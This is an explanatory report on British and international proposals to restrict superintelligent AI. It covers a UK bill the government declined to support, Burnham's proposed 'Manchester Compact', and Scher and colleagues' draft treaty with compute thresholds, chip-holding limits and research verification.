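More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that ministers were considering narrower measures on national security. Bills without government support rarely become law in Britain. The bill was due for its second reading, the first full debate, on 13 November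 and was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Burnham has since proposed an international accord, the "Manchester Compact". On 30 November he told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and public benefit. These are close to the Commons committee's proposals but do not include a ban.

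Burnham hopes to secure agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27–28 November 2027, but he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The United States belongs to the G20, but Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. Without American support, the compact would not cover most of the leading developers.

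### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues' draft would go much further than any existing law. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the draft would forbid training new models of that size, though people could keep using existing ones. It would also restrict research that could produce superintelligence with less computing power. The halt could last for decades.

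To make cheating difficult, the draft would bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each could perform 10^15 calculations a second and ran at half speed, they would reach the monitoring threshold in about two weeks but take four years to reach the prohibited level. A cheat could train a small model in secret but would need many more chips to train a large one quickly. Better algorithms would weaken this protection, so the draft also covers research.

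Verifying the limits on research is harder, because people can develop ideas without a data centre. Scher and colleagues suggest interviews and whistleblowers, among other methods. Governments would have to question scientists about their work, and a state that already persecutes scientists could use the agreement as an excuse for doing so.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would give up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets during inspections. They also acknowledge that it creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. They believe the proposal could have prevented superintelligence if governments had adopted it when it was written in 2025, but that the political will did not exist.

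The United States and China would be the first members of the council that governs the agreement. A small council could change the rules quickly as technology improved. But most countries would depend on two rivals to make decisions about a danger that threatens everyone, and to judge when it was safe to start again.
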